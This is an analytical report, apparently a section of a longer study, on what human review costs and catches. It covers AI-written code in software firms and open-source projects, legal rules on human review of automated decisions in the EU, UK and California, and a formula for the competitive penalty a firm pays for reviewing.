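Across all the projects that Duma and colleagues examined, 61% of AI-written pull requests had no human or automated review. In the projects that also had human-written pull requests, the figure was 29%, compared with 35% for the human-written ones. In the data from Bodkin and colleagues, the gap in review between AI-written and human-written pull requests disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few busy projects with little review can therefore make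 it look as if people neglect to review AI-written code everywhere.

The 79% also does not reflect any checking by the person who opened the pull request. Fewer than 2% of merged pull requests opened by an AI agent's own account received no human feedback. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may mostly use AI for easy tasks, which would need less review.

The decline in comments is clearer. Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by 64% for AI-written changes between early 2024 and June 2026, measured against the level for all changes before coding agents. They fell by 54% for changes with no detectable AI, though some of these probably contained AI-written code. Excluding a few accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests, the review rate for changes without detectable AI stayed near 80% throughout. As at the company, most of the decline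 in human review would not have been visible from the review rate alone.

### Defects that revert rates miss

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. As human review declined at the company, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, so there was probably no sudden surge in bad changes. But the share can fall even when the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's reverts by 1.4 and total pull requests by 1.8. A developer with two reverts among 100 pull requests would then have 2.8 among 180, and the share would fall from 2% to 1.6%.

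The revert rate also counts only defects that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. It leaves out bugs that developers fix with a new pull request, outages that engineers end without a revert, faults that no customer has run into yet, and code that works but is hard to change later.

Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the same level of AI use, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues did not have the company's records of reported problems, so they could not tell whether developers were repairing old defects or new ones in AI-written code. As a partial check, they looked at the two weeks after developers merged an AI-written pull request of their own. Those developers opened more bug fixes than usual, but also more new features, by about the same margin, which suggests they were busier in general rather than fixing the AI's mistakes. The check does not cover fixes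 by other developers or problems that appeared later.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A company that drops human review still has automatic tests, but these only catch problems someone thought to test for. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often human reviewers reject code that passes automatic tests. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. METR did not tell the maintainers which pull requests came from AI.

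METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests.

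Some of the rejected code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Some solved the problem but broke another part of the program, and some did not solve the problem. A company would probably notice a broken feature and undo the change, but developers rarely revert working code for being wordy. Without human review, wordy code could accumulate for years without raising the revert rate.

Today's agents would probably do better. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Each model had only one attempt, while a human developer normally revises the code after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. They also rejected almost a third of the code their own projects had once accepted, so some of their objections to the AI's code were presumably matters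 of taste.

### What automated reviewers catch

The company used AI reviewers as well as tests, and they read most of its pull requests. Such reviewers have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had since confirmed. The best reviewer named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for one using a model from five months earlier.

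The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. Using it alongside human reviewers should catch more bugs than using either alone, because it found most of the bugs that the original process let through but missed about a fifth of those that people caught.

AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on private code from one large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. They also had more trouble with large changes. The company that doubled its output had private code, its pull requests were getting larger, and its records end before the best of these models came out. Its AI reviewers therefore probably missed considerably more bugs than the best result suggests. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, which developers have to spend time dismissing.

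Human reviewers share knowledge as well as find bugs. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers also asked developers to explain their choices, discussed tests and passed on knowledge about the project. Developers adopted 56.5% of the changes suggested by people and 16.6% of those suggested by AI, although AI reviewers made more suggestions. When people comment less, developers learn less about their colleagues' code, and neither reverts nor bug counts measure that loss.

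### What the old level of review would have cost

The company's figures allow a rough estimate of how much output it would have lost by keeping its earlier review standards. In the example that starts with 100 pull requests, people ended up reviewing 211 of 310. If they could not have reviewed more, keeping the old coverage of 89% would have limited the company to about 237 pull requests, 24% fewer than 310. If it had still required written comments on 39% of pull requests, the 65 commented reviews would have been enough for about 167, or 46% fewer.

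Both are high estimates of the gross cost, because reviewers might have done more if the company had required it, and the company could have hired more reviewers or had developers write less code and review more. Both estimates are also in pull requests, not revenue. Still, the company had to give up some output, some speed or some review, and it mostly gave up review. It accepted a longer wait for the changes that people still examined closely, while most other changes avoided that wait. This was the easy choice because the target counted merged pull requests whether or not anyone had read them.

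## From written code to released software across 100,000 developers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers past the pull request to the finished product. They estimate that three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The gap between 180% and 30% does not measure the effect of human review alone, because several other things contribute to it, and the study attributes no particular share of it to review.

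### From a line of code to a release

Suppose a developer adds a search box to a program. Each project has its own repository, which stores its code and the history of every change. The developer writes lines of code in the project's files and saves related changes as a commit, with a short description. A commit is easy to undo. One or more commits make up a pull request, which someone merges into the main branch, the project's shared version of the code. Eventually someone packages the code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes.

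AI tools have entered this chain at different points. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot offered from June 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Synchronous agents, which arrived in early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the developer watches. Asynchronous agents followed in May 2025. They work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

### How the study chose its comparison group

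Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records up to March 2026 with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot. They ran a matched event study, which aligns developers by the week they started using a tool. Like the study of one company, it compares changes in output, but it pairs each adopter with a similar developer who never adopted any of the tools.

People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, which could make the tool look more effective than it is. For most of the AI tools, Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each user with a control developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. For the other tools, the control had to have made a commit and opened a pull request in the same week of the previous year. From these candidates, they picked the developer whose commit count over the preceding 11 weeks was closest to the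 user's. They drew controls from the previous year because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately, and those who don't use it may be less active.

The results are averages of individual percentage changes, so the 180% increase doesn't mean that these developers' combined output nearly tripled. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The difference matters here because synchronous agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

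### Where the gains shrink

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed.

| | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
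| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers, most of whom adopted their tools three years apart. Asynchronous agents have no separate release figure because the records can't show how much an agent's code contributed to a release. The figure for synchronous agents may include some of that contribution, since many developers in that group used both kinds of agent.

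The gain in releases also varied between tools. It was 29% for Claude Code users, but users of Copilot's synchronous agent had no reliable gain, even though they opened about a fifth more pull requests.

Demirer and colleagues checked whether busy periods explained the results by applying the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run the same way on any computer. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits and had 12% more releases. If Docker had no effect on productivity, these increases would be due to bias in the method, and synchronous agents would have raised releases by only about 8%. Docker probably does help developers, so the bias is likely smaller. The estimate for autocomplete has better support, at least for commits, because earlier field experiments with the same tool found a gain of about 26%, compared with 36% here.

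### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google Play had been adding fewer apps each year, but monthly additions recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

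Total use of the new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. On the App Store, where the researchers had to rely on ratings to measure use, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The additional apps may be worse, perhaps because their developers still lack the time to test and improve them. But users also have limited time and attention, so a good new app can go unnoticed among twice as many others. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. If users' attention is the limit, faster review would add more unused apps.

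Software that organisations write for themselves also doesn't appear in app stores. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. These answers don't show how much money the organisations saved or whether their own tools worked. Still, some of the missing output may be in use inside companies, where public release records wouldn't show it either.

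### How human effort limits output

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a production function, a formula that gives the output of a process from its inputs. Each step after the first combines what arrives from the previous step with effort at the current one:

Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the step's output, X is machine output from the previous step, H is human effort at this step, and a is the weight on machine output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution because σ stays the same however much of each input a firm uses.

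Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. At that value, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to machine output, a cost-minimising firm would use only about 2.5% less of it per unit of machine output. The firm can't save much by switching to machine output because it needs both in roughly fixed proportions.

An example with equal weights shows what this implies. The weights are chosen for illustration and are not the paper's calibration:

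Y = [0.5X^(−3) + 0.5H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

When machine output X and human effort H are both 1, total output Y is also 1. If machine output doubles and human effort stays the same, Y = (0.0625 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21, a gain of 21%. As X grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. More machine output can therefore raise total output by at most about 26%, and the first doubling provides most of that gain. After that doubling, 10% more machine output would add 0.9% to the total, while 10% more human effort would add 8.7%.

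The maximum gain depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling machine output | Gain from unlimited machine output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |

Data from a period when machine output has roughly doubled would barely distinguish the last two rows, yet they imply completely different futures.

Demirer and colleagues give machine output a weight of 0.75 at every step. They calibrated this weight on autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. The predictions below start from the 228% gain in lines and apply the formula five times.

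| | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, so in this model they must also help with later steps, as Demirer and colleagues conclude. The limit on output may therefore rise as AI takes over more of the steps from writing code to releasing it.

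The calibration fits well, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results. It also assumes that both numbers are the same at every step and that human effort stays fixed, although developers who save time on coding can spend some of it on testing or review. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have identified the real production function. Lines of code also rose among Docker adopters, by 183%, so much of the 228% increase from which the calibration starts may have little to do with AI.

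### How much of the shortfall is review

If releases had grown as fast as commits, they would have reached 2.8 times their earlier level instead of 1.3 times. Demirer and colleagues mention pull request review as a human bottleneck, alongside launching apps, but their model combines review with coordination and design decisions at every step, so it can't isolate review's share of the gap. If review explained the whole gap, it would have prevented more than half of developers' potential releases.

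Much of the code the study counted had already passed any review its project required. Except for work by asynchronous agents, the study counted only commits on the main branch, which code reaches when someone merges it or when a project lets developers add it directly. It counted pull requests when developers opened them, so rejections can't explain why pull requests grew so much less than lines of code. Some of that gap may reflect AI's tendency to write longer code.

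The later measures can stay flat even when nothing is delaying the work. "Projects" means the number of repositories a developer contributed to in a week, so doing twice as much work on a single project doesn't change it. The release figure counts how many of a developer's recent projects shipped at least one release that week, so a monthly release with twice as many improvements counts the same as before. It also covers only developers whose projects had a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample and anyone who shipped a first product thanks to AI.

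In many public projects, developers still have to read the code but don't have to wait for a separate reviewer. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 pull requests by AI agents. For 78.9% of these pull requests, the same developer did the reviewing, correcting and merging.

Review is a more plausible bottleneck inside companies. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard on more than 700 software companies. After companies introduced AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more code and opened 23% more pull requests, but pull requests took 49% longer to merge. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often, and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. This fits the heavier load on reviewers that He and colleagues found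 at one company.

Despite the headline, Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and features that companies marked as complete, and this number did not reliably change. The longer wait doesn't prove that review held it down. A company can merge pull requests at the same rate despite longer waits if more of them are waiting at once, and requests for changes may prevent mistakes that would have cost more to fix later.

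Reviewers are also right to reject some code. According to a Linux Foundation report cited in TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time*, people describe a quarter of pull requests as low-quality "AI slop". Rejecting such code lowers the number of releases, but the only real loss is the reviewer's time.

People in the industry often blame review, usually together with other work. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cites a GitLab survey in which 85% of 1,528 professionals said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab sells tools for these later stages, and its report also mentions delays in compliance, security scanning and deployment. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports Demirer's view that some bottlenecks are technical tasks people must do because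 AI is bad at them. People would still have to do that work if an approval step were removed.

The missing share can't be calculated from the production function either. In the example with equal weights, doubling machine output raised the total to 1.21. Suppose review takes 25% of the human effort after coding, and developers could drop it, spend the time on their other tasks and still produce equally good software. Effort on those tasks would rise by a third and output would reach 1.54, so output with review is 21% lower than it could be. If review takes only 5% of the effort, dropping it would raise output to 1.27, and output with review is about 4% lower than it could be. Both cases have the same elasticity and the same initial gain of 21%, so telling them apart requires knowing how much of their time developers spend on review. Demirer and colleagues did not measure that share, and it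 probably rises as coding gets faster.

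## Laws that require human review of automated decisions

When software decides who gets a loan, a home or a job, the law often limits a company's choice about how much human review to use. EU, UK and Californian laws all give people some role in these decisions, mostly supervising the system or reviewing complaints. They seldom require a person to approve every case. California's official forecast was that its rules on automated decisions would cost $835 million in the first year. The forecast used a software developer's wage for every hour of work and gave no separate figure for human review.

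### What each law demands

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can still automate its refusals if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Otherwise, a person must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect. When the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can demand that a person intervene and can contest the decision.

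European regulators don't accept a routine signature as human involvement. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still covers the scoring when an employee at the lender nearly always follows the score.

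The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions took effect in February 2026 and let firms automate most significant decisions even if none of the three exceptions applies. Tighter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Firms must tell people about an automated decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

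Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Firms that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These people generally don't have to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

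California approved its rules for automated decisions on 22 September 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote them. They apply to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making on lending, housing, education, employment, pay or healthcare. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

| Law | What people do | When they act | Applies from |
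|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part in the decision, or review it on request where the law allows full automation | Before or after the decision | May 2018 |
| UK rules | Review the decision on request | Usually after | February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Supervise the system and override or stop it | While it is in use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's rules | Hear appeals, or decide cases for people who opt out | After an appeal or opt-out | January 2027 |

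### A landlord's options in California

A large property company that uses software to accept or reject tenants can avoid California's rules on automated decisions by having an employee decide with the software's help. The employee must know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision, according to *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a guide by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

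If the company automates the decision, it must normally let applicants opt out and have another way to decide the cases of those who do. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if rejected applicants can appeal to a person who must consider any supporting information they send and can overturn the decision. Employers and schools don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for some decisions, such as hiring, admissions and the allocation of work, as long as the software works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

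These options need very different amounts of labour. Suppose the company receives 10,000 applications a year and rejects 4,000. Suppose also that a person takes half an hour per case and costs $50 an hour, that 5% of applicants would opt out, and that 5% of rejected applicants would appeal.

| Arrangement | Cases people handle | Hours a year | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every application | 10,000 | 5,000 | $250,000 |
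| Applicants can opt out | 500 | 250 | $12,500 |
| Rejected applicants can appeal | 200 | 100 | $5,000 |

The numbers are invented, and an appeal may well take longer than a first decision. But having a person decide every case would cost 50 times as much as handling appeals, so few firms with many applicants would do it just to avoid the rules. The employment law firm Littler advises employers to weigh the burden of meaningful human involvement against the cost of compliance. It considers such involvement impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs, but feasible when a manager uses software to help evaluate individual employees.

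A firm could also try to avoid both costs by exaggerating a minimal human role. In a comment published by EPIC, a US privacy group, a coalition warned that even slight human involvement would exempt software from the narrowed rules. Employers would decide for themselves whether their software was exempt, and workers might never learn that it was in use. The final definition requires the reviewer to do more than sign off, which should make this harder, but regulators would still have to find out what the reviewer did.

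A California law of September 2026 against dismissals decided by AI alone covers far fewer decisions. Such a rule requires a person to judge each case before the dismissal, but this need not take much time. An employer that dismissed 50 people a year and spent two hours on each case would need 100 hours a year.

### How California arrived at $835 million

The agency published its first forecast in August 2024, when the draft rules also covered "extensive profiling", such as monitoring workers or targeting adverts, and the use of personal data to train certain kinds of AI.

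In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that California's privacy law covered 52,326 businesses in the state. The law applies to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million or that handle or sell enough personal data. They could not tell how many of these businesses made the kind of automated decisions that the draft regulations covered, so they calculated the cost if a quarter, half or all of them did.

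They then estimated that compliance would take each business four to six hours a day for 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours. At $91.14 an hour, the average wage of a software developer in California, that costs $21,874 to $32,810. The totals below use the midpoint, 300 hours at a cost of $27,342.

| Share of businesses that must comply | Number of businesses | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $358 million |
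| 50% | 26,163 | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1,431 million |
| Average of the three | about 30,500 | $835 million |

For later years, they assumed annual costs would be 15 to 30% of the first-year cost, which gives $125 million to $250 million a year, or roughly $4,100 to $8,200 per business. They expected the percentage to fall over time as other places passed similar laws.

The package of privacy regulations would cost $3.5 billion in its first year. The rules on automated decisions would account for about a quarter of that, and cybersecurity audits for most of the rest.

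Behnke and colleagues based the number of hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. That number combines the work on notices, opt-outs, requests for information and tests of profiling software, so the cost of human appeals can't be separated out. The forecast appears to cover mainly the cost of building a system to receive requests. Behnke and colleagues reason, for example, that businesses already have ways for customers to opt out of the sale of their data and need developers to extend them.

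The estimate leaves out the cost of the people who would then decide the appeals, so it is the same for a business that automates a thousand decisions a year as for one that automates a million. The allowance for later years is a fixed percentage of the first-year cost, so it doesn't depend on the number of appeals either. For the property company, appeals would add $5,000 a year, about as much as the official allowance for a later year. With a million applications and the same rates of rejection and appeal, they would add $500,000.

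Behnke and colleagues also count only costs beyond those that existing law already imposes. This is the right method for judging a new regulation, but it understates the total cost of human review to a business because the forecast leaves out the pay of employees whose work another law already requires.

### What the narrower rules changed

The California Privacy Protection Agency considered a less strict version of its draft rules in 2024. Its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* puts the first-year cost of that version at $286 million to $1.1 billion, about a fifth less than the draft's. The agency rejected that version but later narrowed the rules much further.

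According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the rules now apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. Profiling and AI training no longer bring a business under this part of the regulations. The agency also removed a duty to test software that identifies or profiles people by their physical features. It now expects 5,233 businesses, or 10% of the original number, to have to comply, at a cost of $447.7 million over ten years.

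The agency's two forecasts cover different periods, but adding nine later years to the original first-year cost makes them roughly comparable:

| | Draft of 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that must comply | about 30,500 | 5,233 |
| Cost over ten years | $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Cost per business over ten years | $64,000 to $101,000 | $86,000 |

The expected cost per business stayed within its earlier range, so almost all of the saving comes from covering fewer businesses. The agency chose the 10% figure based on its own "knowledge and expertise". If 20% of businesses had to comply at the same cost each, the ten-year total would be about $900 million.

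The forecast ten-year cost of all the regulations fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Based on the reconstruction above, narrowing the rules on automated decisions seems to account for between a third and a half of that reduction. This share is approximate because the agency had already revised some of its figures between the two forecasts. Much of the rest came from cheaper cybersecurity audits.

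Forecast compliance costs fell partly because the forecast no longer counts some businesses that still pay for human review. A lender or landlord whose employees already decide each case is left out, but it pays those employees as before. If another business adds a person to the process to avoid the rules, the forecast leaves out that salary too. A state could in principle report very low compliance costs while nearly every firm paid people to make decisions.

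### The business critics' higher estimate

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned a review of the 2024 forecast. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, argue that the agency greatly underestimated the costs. They don't offer a complete alternative total, and they give a specific number for only one of their three main corrections.

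The agency counted only wages, but employers also pay for health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, and some would have to pay overtime, so some increase is reasonable. Genest and Williams correct for this by adding 30%, which raises the first-year cost of the whole package by about $1 billion. The same increase would raise the cost of the rules on automated decisions from $835 million to about $1.09 billion.

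A second correction would include businesses outside California that sell to Californians. Genest and Williams believe there are tens of thousands of them and that their first-year costs could reach several billion dollars. If there were as many of them as there are Californian businesses, with the same average cost, they would add another $3.5 billion. This would raise the total but not the cost to any single firm.

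Of the costs missing from the official forecast, operating costs matter most for human review. Genest and Williams list receiving opt-outs, passing them to the right team, running a non-automated process for each kind of decision and answering questions about the software. They also expect automated systems to become less reliable if the people who opt out differ from those who stay. They say the missing costs could easily add billions of dollars, but don't estimate how many people would opt out or how long each case would take.

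Genest and Williams base their largest figures on AI's effect on the whole economy. They cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global output by 7%, which would be worth about $400 billion a year in California by 2036. They argue that rules that stifled even a small part of this gain would cost tens of billions. The rules would have to prevent 2.5% of the gain to cost $10 billion a year. Genest and Williams give no evidence that the rules would do this, and the final rules affect far fewer uses of AI than the draft they reviewed.

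The California Privacy Protection Agency changed some of its rules in response to such criticism. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it repeatedly explains that a change was made to simplify implementation for businesses. When commenters said the definition of automated decision-making was too broad, the agency replied that the definition addressed a higher-risk use of technology, one without human involvement. The California Chamber of Commerce had also asked for 24 months to comply, but the agency set the compliance date 12 months after the regulations took effect.

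The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* predicts small losses of revenue as some customers move to businesses in other states. Based on the ten-year forecast, the rules on automated decisions would cost a business with $28 million in revenue about 0.03% of that revenue a year. A typical business would pay $20,431 a year for all the regulations together, or 0.07% of revenue. Neither percentage includes the full cost of human reviewers.

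The critics' point about other states weakens the claim that the law puts Californian companies at a large disadvantage. If a Texan company must follow the same rules when it sells to Californians, it gains little advantage over a Californian rival in that market. The Californian company is still at a disadvantage when it sells elsewhere or competes with businesses too small for the law to cover. Similarly, trading firms lost little business to risk checks when all their competitors had to accept the same delay.

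These figures don't allow an estimate of net cost, because the agency put no dollar value on correcting a wrongful refusal of a home or a job. It expects the regulations to bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, but all of that comes from reduced cybercrime, which it attributes to the audits and risk assessments. Genest and Williams dispute the cybercrime forecast behind the 2024 version. They say an error in averaging growth rates made it more than ten times too high by 2036.

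### The European Commission's price for oversight

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it separately estimated that the time spent on human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on how the system was used. It put the price of an average high-risk system at around €170,000.

At €40 an hour, that sum pays for 125 to 200 hours a year, or about 35 to 55 minutes per working day. At two minutes per case, an employee could check 17 to 27 cases a day. A bank with thousands of applications could not have a person decide each one within that budget, but Article 14 doesn't require it to. The estimate is plausible as the cost of an employee who watches for faults and looks into unusual results.

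Even for a medium-sized lender with 20,000 applications a year, reviewing every application for two minutes would take about 670 hours and cost roughly €27,000, more than three times the top of the Commission's range. A reviewer who has to read the applicant's file would probably need longer than two minutes.

### What the forecasts cannot replace

To find out what a right to human review costs, a firm would have to count the cases:

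annual cost of reviewers = automated decisions × share that people challenge × hours per review × hourly cost

None of the official figures for California includes the share of people who ask for a review, yet the cost depends heavily on it. For a firm that makes a million decisions a year and spends half an hour on each review at $50 an hour, reviews cost $25,000 a year if one person in a thousand asks for one and $1.25 million if one in twenty does.

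Evidence from other areas gives only a rough idea of what share of decisions will lead to a request for review. Uploaders appealed about 3% of YouTube's removals in spring 2020, but someone refused a flat or a job has more at stake. The share also depends on how the firm tells people about review. A clear notice with a simple form will attract more requests than a link at the bottom of a privacy policy, so firms with identical software could have very different review costs.

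California's rules on automated decisions and Article 14 do not apply yet, so firms cannot measure the cost of complying with them. The GDPR has been in force long enough for firms to count requests for human intervention, the hours spent on them and the decisions reversed. Those would be records of actual work, while California's figure is a forecast, which fell from 30,500 businesses to 5,233 within about a year, partly because the rules changed and partly because of the agency's own judgement.

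The reversal rate could also be used to calculate the cost of each correction. In the property company's example, 200 appeals cost $5,000, so if reviewers reversed 20 decisions, each correction would cost $250. A landlord might gain less than that from accepting one tenant instead of another, while the tenant could gain much more. As with removed videos, the rate would be little help in estimating errors among people who never appealed.

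A comparison between firms would have to include those that changed their process because of the law. Some may have an employee take part in every decision, and others may stop using the software. Neither group would record any appeals, but both would bear a cost in salaries or lost output. Counting appeals only at firms that remain automated would therefore leave out the most expensive responses to the law.

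## From the cost of review to a competitive penalty

When a law requires lenders to hear appeals, they all have to pay reviewers, but a lender that hears appeals voluntarily may lose business to one that doesn't. Review therefore carries a competitive penalty only if some rivals avoid its cost. The size of the penalty also depends on how much profit each case brings in and how many losses the reviewers prevent.

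### The nine cases side by side

| Case | Human decision point | Measured cost | Measured benefit | Strength of evidence | Did rivals bear the same cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange floors | A person executed each trade | 10 seconds per market order instead of less than one | Spreads about 0.5 basis points narrower | Good on speed and spreads, weak on lost business | No |
| Pre-trade risk checks | People set limits in advance | 2–3 microseconds (sellers' claims); $82,000 a year per firm (forecast) | Unmeasured, but Knight lost over $460 million when its controls failed | Weak | Yes, since 2011 |
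| Lending experiments | An underwriter decided instead of software | About 9% less profit per loan | 13% fewer late payments where suppliers could adjust a model | Randomised, but few firms | No |
| Mortgage processing | An underwriter approved each loan | About 2 days per completed purchase loan | Fewer defaults on car loans after the pandemic shock | Moderate | Only until software spread |
| Content moderation | A reviewer checked each video | 65 cents instead of 2–28 cents | About 118 fewer errors in 1,500 videos than the cheapest model | One company's test | No |
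| Approval prompts | A user approved each action | Users without prompts shipped about 25% more pull requests | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands | Seller's data, and users chose their own setting | No |
| Code review at one company | A colleague reviewed each change | AI-written changes took 22% longer | Unmeasured | Good records, one firm | No |
| Software output | People reviewed, tested and released code | Commits rose 180% but releases only 30%; review's share unknown | Unmeasured | Large sample, weak on review | Unknown |
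| Legal review | People supervise systems or hear appeals | $835 million in the first year (forecast for a draft since narrowed) | No dollar value | Official forecast | Yes, where the law applies |

Nobody can average these figures, because they are in seconds, cents, pull requests and dollars. Delay also matters more in some markets than in others. A ten-second wait sent some share traders elsewhere, while two extra days make little difference to a mortgage that takes weeks.

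The benefit of human review depends on what the reviewer knows and cares about. The car lender's underwriters had mostly the same information as the software and made less profitable decisions. Suppliers who knew their customers personally improved on a credit model. Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to protect, and they stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

The randomised experiment by Jansen and colleagues measured the effect of replacing people with software, not of removing the people who review the software. Only the exchange cases show changes in market share over several years, and in those cases the effect of human delay is mixed with the effects of new rules, fees and competitors.

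### The penalty formula

The competitive penalty from review, as a share of profit, is:

penalty per case = review coverage × (labour cost + profit lost to delay − losses prevented) / profit per case

The three amounts in brackets are averages per reviewed case. Profit per case is what the firm would earn without review. The formula assumes that rivals do not review. If they do, the firm should subtract their review cost from its own.

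Suppose a firm earns a profit of $40 per case before review costs. A review takes 12 minutes at $50 an hour, which costs $10. The wait drives away 3% of the reviewed customers, which costs another $1.20 per reviewed case. Review therefore costs $11.20 per reviewed case, before counting any benefits. The firm gives up 2.8% of its profit if it reviews 10% of its cases, and 28% if it reviews all of them.

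Review pays for itself if it prevents more than $11.20 of loss per reviewed case. If a mistake costs the firm $400, its reviewers need to prevent one mistake in about every 36 cases to break even. If they prevent more, the penalty is negative, and the firm has an advantage over one that does not review.

A penalty of 28% of profit is a much smaller share of revenue. If customers pay $200 per case, the firm could recover the $11.20 by raising its price by 5.6%. Some customers would leave, and how many depends on how similar the competing products are.

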